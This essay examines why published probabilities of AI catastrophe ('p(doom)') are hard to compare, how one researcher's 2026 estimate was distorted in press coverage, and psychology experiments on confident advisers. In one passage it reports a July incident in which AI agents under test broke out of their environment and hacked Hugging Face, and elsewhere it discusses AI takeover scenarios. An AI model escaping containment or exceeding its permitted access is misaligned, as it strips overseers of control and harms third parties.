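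There is some evidence that the real lists lean towards high numbers, though they may not be skewed that badly, and a flat 0% from a famous investor is striking too. In Wikipedia's table, 13 of the 39 people have a figure of 50% or more, not counting Hinton, who has one figure above 50% and one below. PauseAI's own note on a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers gives median answers of 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording, so at least half of the respondents answered 10% or lower. Part of the gap could arise because the survey and the table don't cover exactly the same event.

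### What a list can and can't show

Although the lists are selective, they can show that some senior people inside the AI industry take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. A few good examples are enough to prove that, no matter who is missing. Amodei's answer alone shows that outsiders aren't the only ones who worry. The lists also show that answers range from 0% to more than 99%. Adding more people could only widen that range, though some of it comes from speakers who mean different things by doom.

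Anyone averaging the estimates in Wikipedia's table would have to decide what number to use for ">0%", whether to count Karnofsky as 50%, and how to combine Legg's one-year extinction risk with Amodei's estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly". The average would depend on those decisions as much as on anyone's beliefs about AI.

A list can't show a trend either, because that would take the same people answering the same question at intervals. Most people in the table have a single entry, from whichever year an editor found a quotation. On a graph of the numbers by date, Legg would be fourteen years out of place, and nine of the 39 would be missing because their entries have no date. Bengio's change of outlook in 2026 would also be missing, since he didn't express it as a percentage.

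Some of these faults are easy to avoid. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, keeps a list that gives each estimate's outcome and source, and usually a deadline. It includes two estimates from Toby Ord for 2020. He gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity would fail to survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than humans is created this century. Wikipedia lists only the 10% and dates it October 2023, when ABC published an article about it. Because the AI Impacts list includes both questions, readers can see that the two numbers don't contradict each other.

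Even that careful list includes only people who chose to state an estimate in public. To find out whether there is a consensus, a researcher has to ask everyone in a defined group the same question and count the people who don't answer.

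## Why two people's numbers are often not comparable

People who are asked the same question about p(doom) may interpret it differently, and a percentage alone doesn't show how. They may have different outcomes, deadlines or conditions in mind, or assume different responses to the danger from governments and companies. Some may give a number based only on their own reasoning, while others adjust theirs toward the views of people who disagree. Any of these choices can change a person's number a lot, even if their beliefs stay the same.

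### Nine numbers from one set of beliefs

Suppose Maria thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, she sees a 30% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from humans. She expects half of takeovers to end in extinction, so she puts the chance of extinction at 15%. She sees a further 20% chance of some other irreversible ruin, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever, which brings the total chance of ruin if superintelligence arrives to 50%. For simplicity, assume that these disasters can't happen without superintelligence and that any that do happen come soon after it arrives.

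Her probability of extinction by 2036 is then

0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06

or 6%. The same multiplication gives the other figures with a date.

| Outcome | By 2036 | By 2100 | If superintelligence is built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6% | 13.5% | 15% |
| AI takeover | 12% | 27% | 30% |
| Any irreversible ruin | 20% | 45% | 50% |

Maria could honestly give any of these nine numbers as her p(doom). If she said 6% in one interview and 50% in the next, a host who heard both would think she had become eight times as worried, when she had only switched from the top-left number in the table to the bottom-right one.

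Two people can also give the same number but disagree sharply. Suppose Tom and Maria both say 30%. Tom means the chance of extinction by 2036, while Maria means the chance of a takeover if superintelligence is built. Maria would answer 6% to Tom's question, because she thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. If Tom agrees with her 40%, he must think the chance of it killing everyone is 75% (0.30 / 0.40).

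An estimate with a short deadline depends heavily on how fast the speaker expects AI to improve. In the discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which complained about the term's ambiguity, one commenter described people who think that today's language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that AGI will be hard to align. They might give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030, so an interviewer who asked only about 2030 would take them for optimists.

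The condition can make as much difference as the deadline. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% if superintelligence is created. A month earlier Evan Hubinger had put the death of all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The numbers look far apart, but someone who gave superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving in that decade could accept both, since 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%. (This assumes that Irving meant extinction.)

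The choice of outcome can also hide agreement. Vitalik Buterin has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A reader who compared Buterin's numbers with other people's gave a p(doom) of 60%, five times as high, but put extinction by 2050 at only 10%. The two roughly agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone by 2050. They disagree on how likely AI is to cause an irreversible catastrophe later, or one that doesn't kill everyone.

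### Paul Christiano's several answers

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later became head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, published a real set of numbers like Maria's. He had mentioned a few figures on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them, so he wrote *My views on "doom"*, which answers several versions of the question separately.

Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that turns his estimates into diagrams, splits this into 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI", which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of that 20%, and other causes, such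 as a more destructive war, accounted for the remaining 9.

His highest figure was 46%, for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It contains the 22% for takeover and the 9% for deaths without a takeover, which leaves

46 − 22 − 9 = 15

percentage points for people ruining the future in some other way. One reader, whose own figure for this outcome was 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. They were less far apart than the reader had thought.

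None of these estimates is exactly the probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. His ten-year window starts when powerful AI arrives, not on a calendar date. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the disaster would fall within his window but too late to be included in a forecast for 2050.

Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", so he didn't mean 22% to be more exact than "about a fifth". He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate.

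In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. That sounds more urgent than his 2023 post, but the two can't be compared numerically because the new statement covers a shorter period and includes no percentage.

### What the speaker assumes about other people

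Christiano's estimates took into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a disaster. When a reader asked what would happen without those efforts, he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50%, compared with his original 15%. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, because a company that makes its product behave well to sell it is already making some effort.

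Another participant in that discussion was at least 95% sure that things would go badly if governance failed, but hesitated to estimate how likely it was to fail. Such a person can sound nearly certain of doom or unable to estimate it, depending on how the interviewer phrases the question.

Assumptions about regulation matter especially when people use an estimate to argue about policy. If a forecaster says 5% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate is not an argument against regulation. A reader commenting on the essayist Richard Hanania's article about p(doom) noted that some of the optimistic forecasts probably count on governments to ban or curb the technology.

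Anyone who gives a number also has to decide how much weight to give other people's opinions. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures. His independent impression, based on his own reasoning, was above 50%. His all-things-considered view, after he gave weight to people who disagreed with him, was 10–20%. Both were sincere, but a journalist who quoted only the first would report a figure more than twice as high as one who quoted only the second.

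Someone consulting only one expert probably wants an estimate that takes other experts' views into account, because it uses more information, but someone who plans to average many experts should ask for estimates based only on each expert's own reasoning. Suppose one researcher's own reasoning gives 50% and another's gives 10%, and each then moves halfway towards the other. Both now say 30%. A pollster who collects the adjusted numbers will report a consensus, although they still disagree about the arguments.

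The same worry applies to chatbots' estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a standard survey question about AI risk. The typical answer was 10%, but according to the paper, the models were probably repeating their training data, which include published polls of experts. Adding their answers to a list of expert estimates would count some of the same opinions twice.

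The 10% that Hinton called "not unreasonable" on the BBC in September 2026 was for extinction within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Anyone's probability for that should be lower than their probability for a broader disaster at any time, so comparing the 10% with Hinton's two figures from 2024 doesn't show that he has become less worried.

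### How the question changes the answer

The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each participant got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the team could compare the wordings.

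| What the question asked about | People who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first. Every disaster that people cause by failing to control AI is also a disaster from AI advances, and the first question covers deliberate misuse as well. The narrower event can't be more likely, but it got a higher estimate, as it also had in 2022. Given the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, chance would rarely produce a gap this large in the means. Mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some participants may also have assumed that people would lose control and estimated only the probability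 of disaster if that happened.

Adding a 100-year deadline to the question lowered the mean estimate by less than two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the researchers who were given no deadline were probably thinking of the next century anyway.

In a fourth question, nearly everyone was asked to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9% and the median was 5%. The assumption should raise the probability of an AI disaster, yet the mean was well below the 16.2% for the question without it. People may assign less to the worst category when they have to divide a fixed 100% among several.

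Estimates of when AI will arrive, which feed into any p(doom) with a deadline, also depend on how the question is asked. When participants had to name the year by which AI would have a given chance of arriving, their answers put the 50% point 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they had to give the chance of its arriving by a given year. Grace and colleagues wrote that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording can shift answers this much, even the averages are not an accurate guide.

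The mean and median in the table's last row, 14.4% and 5%, summarise the same 655 answers. At least half of the people said 5% or less, while a minority gave very high numbers that pulled up the mean. A writer can report the survey accurately with either figure, quoting 14.4% to alarm readers or 5% to reassure them.

Grace's team ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 10% of the people the team invited responded and that the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. On the general question about future AI advances, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

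The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents move from one to the other. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there. The survey and the first part of the 2026 panic were more than a year apart. Grace's team also thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

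According to Hanania, a quarter of the respondents in that round answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Differing definitions of doom can't explain all of that spread, because the general question specifies an outcome. But it doesn't specify a deadline or the human response, so respondents have to make their own assumptions about both.

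Answers can be hard to compare even when one survey borrows its question from another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. The audience's median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the 5% median of the researchers surveyed in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The Harvard question also offered ranges to choose from and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would slow AI down. The two medians don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

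### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of question format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. In its survey of 912 American college graduates, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute asked for the answer in the form "1 in X" and first showed some examples of unlikely events. The median for extinction from AI became 1 in 30 million. The first answer is larger by a factor of

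0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

The median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause fell from 5% in one survey to 1 in 15 million in the other. No plausible change in opinion could explain a drop that large.

People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. The odds question came with examples of much lower probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. After seeing these, someone could easily decide that AI extinction was even less likely.

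Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which change mattered more. A reader proposed a sensible follow-up: giving people the rare examples as percentages and common examples, such as rolling a five on a die, as odds.

Specialists may be less easily swayed. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had opinions, and on superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments), who are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues noted that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which makes a drop to one in millions unlikely. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would change an estimate 600-fold.

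### Ten percent of what?

In September 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that all humans will die within a decade, then wrote that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years. The second figure comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and measures something very different.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' ratings of 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and environmental harm. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their ratings. Assuming nobody adopts further measures against AI risks, the experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. Assuming practical precautions are in place,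 they put only five above 10%.

A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a $100 billion loss might kill nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on the financial threshold because money is easy to count. They used 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below it.

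The experts gave the worst category, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe of this size, so 10% isn't the study's overall estimate. Their probability that at least one of the 24 risks would cause such a catastrophe is at least 21.5% and might be much higher. The study doesn't calculate it, and the risks overlap too much for their probabilities to simply be added together.

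Before the press shortened the result, the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers worked on the study, quoted a summary that did the same. The summary mentioned 18 separate risks, then in the next sentence referred to "at least a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) kept "18 of the 24", which takes only a few more words.

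### The least an estimate must state

A usable estimate needs a date and a defined outcome, with a threshold if the outcome includes anything short of extinction. The speaker should also give any conditions the estimate depends on, including what they expect people to do about the danger. Speakers who have adjusted their opinion towards other people's should say so, because otherwise anyone collecting opinions will count some of them twice.

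The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet specified both an outcome and a deadline when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper asked about advanced AI causing human extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology answered between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. Since they were all asked about the same deadline, different deadlines can't explain their disagreement.

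People can supply the missing details in a sentence or two. Instead of "my p(doom) is 14%", Maria could say, "I think there is about a 14% chance that AI kills every human by 2100, allowing for the precautions I expect people to take. I based this on my own reasoning and haven't adjusted it for people who disagree."

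## How a number loses its conditions when it is repeated

A speaker who states an outcome and a deadline can't control whether other people repeat them. In September 2026, one estimate spread around the world in about a day. Its original wording is public, so anyone can compare it with the versions that followed.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about what other people think is possible, and it contains no percentage.

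Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that evening. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him at length. He said that Coxon was correct and that "we" really do believe AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

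In a follow-up, he wrote that he thought the risk from current models was low, as Anthropic had said in its latest risk report. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Hubinger had said whose estimate it was, that 10% was a minimum, what period it covered and which kind of AI he meant. But he put the reassurance about current models in the follow-up, so anyone who shared only his first post left it out, even if they quoted that post in full. He also switched between "we" and "I", which made it easy to mistake his number for the company's.

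### What the reports kept

The table compares Hubinger's posts with the Fox Business report and five others: CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*; the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*; Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), on the San Francisco news site SFist; *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, from the British radio station Gaydio; and an article by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

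| Report | Whose estimate | "More than" | Deadline | Low risk from present models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's posts | "I personally" | yes | next decade | yes |
| CBS News, headline and summary | an Anthropic researcher's | yes | none | no |
| Fox Business, headline | an Anthropic researcher's | yes | next decade | no |
| Fox Business, article | Hubinger's, "personally" | yes | next decade | yes |
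| Gaydio, article | Hubinger's | yes | next decade | yes |
| Los Angeles Times, headline | nobody's | no | none | no |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Anthropic "researchers" | yes | "this decade" | no |
| Los Angeles Times, article | Hubinger's | yes | next decade | no |
| Maxwell, headline | an Anthropic researcher's | no | 10 years | no |
| Maxwell, summary | Hubinger's | no | "in the future" | yes |
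| Maxwell, article | Hubinger's, "personally" | yes | next decade | yes |
| NDTV, article | Geoffrey Hinton's | no | "potentially within a decade" | no |

The conditions are mostly lost in headlines and summaries. Fox Business and Maxwell both quoted Hubinger's statement in full further down. Lack of space explains only some of the cuts, since Fox Business fitted "over 10%" and "within next decade" into its headline. AGCC's *Warning of 10% chance AI could kill all humans within decade*, from a Scottish chamber of commerce, has the same mismatch as Maxwell's report, with "greater than" in the first sentence but not in the headline.

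Dropping "more than" turns a minimum into a best guess. Hubinger's wording is compatible with both 11% and 60%, and strictly speaking he ruled out 10% itself. The error is probably small, since people who say "more than 10%" don't usually mean 60%, but it makes his estimate look more exact than it was. Tom's Hardware kept the words in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, but joked underneath that the chance was slightly less than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. That comparison only works with a single figure.

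The change of deadline matters more. By "the next decade" Hubinger meant the period up to about September 2036, whereas "this decade" ordinarily ends with 2029, only 3.3 years after he wrote. Suppose his estimate were exactly 10% over ten years and the risk were the same every year. The probability of extinction by the end of 2029 would then be

1 − 0.9^(3.3/10) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4%, so the Los Angeles Times' summary roughly tripled the risk for those years. A constant risk is only a convenient assumption. If Hubinger expects superintelligence to arrive in the 2030s, the true gap is wider, and if he expects it within a year or two, it is narrower.

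The likely source of the mistake is Coxon, who had written "by the end of the decade" a few hours earlier. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, but other outlets confused the two. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade", then quoted Hubinger's "next decade" a few lines later. The Hindustan Times made the opposite mistake and attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon, although it also quoted Coxon correctly. India.com's *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?* has the right year in its headline but no probability.

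Leaving out Hubinger's reassurance about present models changes what readers picture. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* says many people couldn't imagine a "chatbot killing us", which was not what Hubinger feared. That reassurance had limits, though. Maxwell reports that Anthropic's August safety report rated the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research and development on its own as low, but with less confidence than before.

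### Conditions that reporters added or changed

Some versions add a condition that Hubinger never stated. Maxwell's summary gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards". She may have meant to be cautious, but the phrase turned Hubinger's overall estimate into a conditional one. He had said that no adequate plan for superintelligence existed yet, which is different from assuming that nobody will find one. If his 10% applied only to a world without safeguards, and he thought that world was 50% likely, his overall estimate could be as low as 5%.

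Many reporters also wrote of a "10% chance AI *could* kill all humans". Read literally, this is the probability that AI becomes able to kill everyone, whether or not it ever does. Hubinger was almost certainly estimating the chance that it happens, but his "it" referred to a sentence containing "could", so the wording is partly his. The body of the Los Angeles Times article avoids the problem by referring to a chance of "human extinction from AI".

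Attribution also became less accurate, especially in speech. On 9 September Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon, appeared in the PBS News Hour segment *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). He summarised the reply from one of Anthropic's top scientists as "we think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which turned Hubinger's personal view into a shared one. A few minutes later, while discussing Coxon, the host, Geoff Bennett, asked what it means "when he says" that there is a "roughly 10 percent chance". This changed "more than" to "roughly" and made the estimate seem to be Coxon's. Bennett did make clear that the danger was a much more capable future system, a point that several written reports had left out.

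Commentators went further. The full title of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes the companies as "knowing" that AI could kill everyone within a decade, but the article attributes that belief to Hubinger personally. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport presented one employee's fear of an accident as a threat from his employer.

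Repetition could also make the estimate sound milder. In an explainer on how AI might kill everyone, Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of it. Hubinger had named a figure, but this phrase, like the ">0%" entries in Wikipedia's table, doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper, was the most careful. It reported that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to extinction, that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, and that no hard data supported the figure. It also added a disclaimer. But it put quotation marks around a tidied version of Hubinger's sentence. Although the meaning was the same, anyone who copied the quotation would have passed on a paraphrase as his words.

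### How Hinton acquired the 10%

On Wednesday 9 September, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton on *Newsnight* whether he agreed with the prediction that the chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within ten years, was above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that humanity had never created beings that might soon be smarter than itself, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He then said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" to him, but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one.

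Derbyshire repeated the first half of this back to him, asking if he had just said that 10% didn't seem an unreasonable estimate that AI could kill all humans. Hinton said "Yes," and she replied, "Wow... oh my God." Her version left out the ten years and his warning that nobody knows how to make the estimate. *Newsnight* posted that exchange on X, with a note that they were discussing an Anthropic researcher's prediction. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected replies to the clip. Several were about her reaction, including one that directed other viewers to the exact second it happens.

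In the NDTV article from the table, Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" of AI killing everyone, and Hubinger doesn't appear. International Business Times quoted Hinton's hedged answer but later listed "Hinton's 10%" and "Hubinger's greater than 10%" as different numbers. The same article quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

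Derbyshire put this 10% figure to Hinton, who judged it reasonable. He rejected 1%, but he might also have accepted 5% or 20% if she had asked about those, and in 2024 he had given 10–20%. One expert gave a number and another didn't object to it, but someone who reads that Hubinger says more than 10% and Hinton says 10% will probably assume that each worked it out separately and got a similar answer. Hinton's agreement is still evidence, since he could have called the figure absurd, but it is weaker evidence than a second independent estimate.

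In China, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), citing Business Insider, also attributed the "more than 10%" to a new source, Jacob Coxon, and said Hinton had largely endorsed his judgment. The headline means roughly that AI disaster is getting closer and that a 10% chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering. The article did include Hinton's changing timeline, which shorter versions omitted. He said he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

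In October Hinton told the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*. He was answering Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the number unscientific. But Hinton gave a range of 10–20% over the coming decades in the same interview. Reporters could reasonably treat that as a forecast, though it differs from the one they attributed to him in September.

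### Why the warning spread

PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views of Coxon's post on 9 September, and Axios reported over 110 million the same day. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put the count at over 150 million a day later, and Tom's Guide gave 164.8 million that week. Coxon's post has no percentage in it, so these figures can't show how many people saw Hubinger's number, with or without its conditions. They also don't show how many people read the post, because X records a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several views.

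Gaydio reports that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the UK Treasury, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI. But Hubinger's estimate can't explain the panic by itself, because the number wasn't new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of a disaster from losing control of AI at 10%. Dario Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% a year before Hubinger's estimate, and most people never heard about it.

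Ramkumar thought the warning got attention mainly because Coxon was leaving the industry after working at two of its top companies, and had nothing obvious to gain. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public. Yet Nolan notes that several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, so a dramatic resignation isn't enough to get attention either.

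This warning differed from others partly because it followed an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini argues that the breach gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue when many were already anxious about jobs and data centres. Anthropic's staff also didn't distance themselves from Coxon. Hubinger, whose job is to make AI safe, said publicly that Coxon was right, and Axios judged that his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". His colleague Samuel Marks also agreed publicly, and added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

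Both explanations are plausible, but the view counts don't show how much each contributed. The breach was two months old when Coxon resigned, and Hubinger replied within hours, so even the earliest of these counts includes people who came to the post because of him. Coxon had also spoken to the *Wall Street Journal* before the news broke and gave a round of interviews afterwards, so some of the attention came from ordinary publicity.

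Forlini also attributes the post's spread to Coxon's "authoritative confidence", though she complains that he offered no documents, named no dangerous project and proposed little that the public could act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Coxon was certain only that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone, which would be true even if they all put the chance at 2%.

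## Experiments on confident and hedged advice

Nobody can tell how much Jacob Coxon's confident tone helped his post spread, because he didn't also publish a hesitant version for comparison. Psychologists can make that comparison in a laboratory by giving people similar advice from advisers who differ in how sure they sound, then measuring whom people believe.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

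Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, but the overconfident one's probabilities were 15 percentage points more extreme. If the calibrated adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident adviser gave it 80%. Both predicted the right direction in 18 of 24 forecasts.

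The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. The adviser's confidence made them think the adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

Another explanation is that the students scored the forecasts one at a time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moderate adviser said 75% every time and the extreme adviser said 90%. With 18 hits and 6 misses, their average Brier scores (where lower is better) are

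moderate: (18 × 0.0625 + 6 × 0.5625) / 24 ≈ 0.19

extreme: (18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 24 = 0.21

The moderate adviser has the smaller average error, but the extreme adviser's number is closer to the outcome 18 times out of 24. Anyone who counted how often each adviser was closer, instead of averaging the errors, would pick the extreme adviser. Sah and colleagues raise the possibility that participants did this, so the experiment may partly measure how people judge accuracy.

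The shortcut has some basis, since people who feel surer are often right more often, though the link can be weak. People also differ in how they use it. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Presumably they reason that someone who knows a subject well also knows what could go wrong. Yet Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, were *more* drawn to the extreme adviser. The results may differ because people who enjoy thinking hard don't necessarily stop to question a first impression.

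The research on reflective thinkers also found that advisers can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if it is lower on average. Someone who gives a single p(doom) can't show this variation the way a weather forecaster can over a week.

### Competition among advisers

If listeners reward confidence, advisers have a reason to exaggerate it. Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* by having advisers sell their advice. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a single customer. Overconfidence helped advisers sell, and they were overconfident in both experiments, but more so when they competed.

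Press accounts describe a game of this kind from Don Moore's research. According to *Convince with Confidence*, volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the weight the adviser had chosen. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reports that the more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and that advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers could only take or leave one person's advice.

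In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. The setting favoured confidence, though, because buyers had little other information. They couldn't hear an adviser's reasons or judge whether the proposed weight was plausible.

Van Zant (2021) considers the possibility that advisers overstate their confidence as a general way of promoting themselves, whatever their listeners seem to want. If so, they would keep overstating it even when listeners rated them lower for it.

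### Exact numbers

Advisers can also sound sure by using exact numbers. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer asked volunteers to judge other people's supposed answers to geography questions. Some answers were more exact than others, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the examples of 20.85 miles and 21 miles. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that volunteers thought people who gave more exact answers were more confident.

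In a second experiment, 163 paid participants played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They guessed the prices of items after hearing suggestions from an audience, some round ($60) and some exact ($63), and then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given exact prices.

This preference is partly justified, since someone who says a journey takes 49 minutes has probably timed it. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, more precise answers tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. Precision also gave information about accuracy that people's confidence ratings did not.

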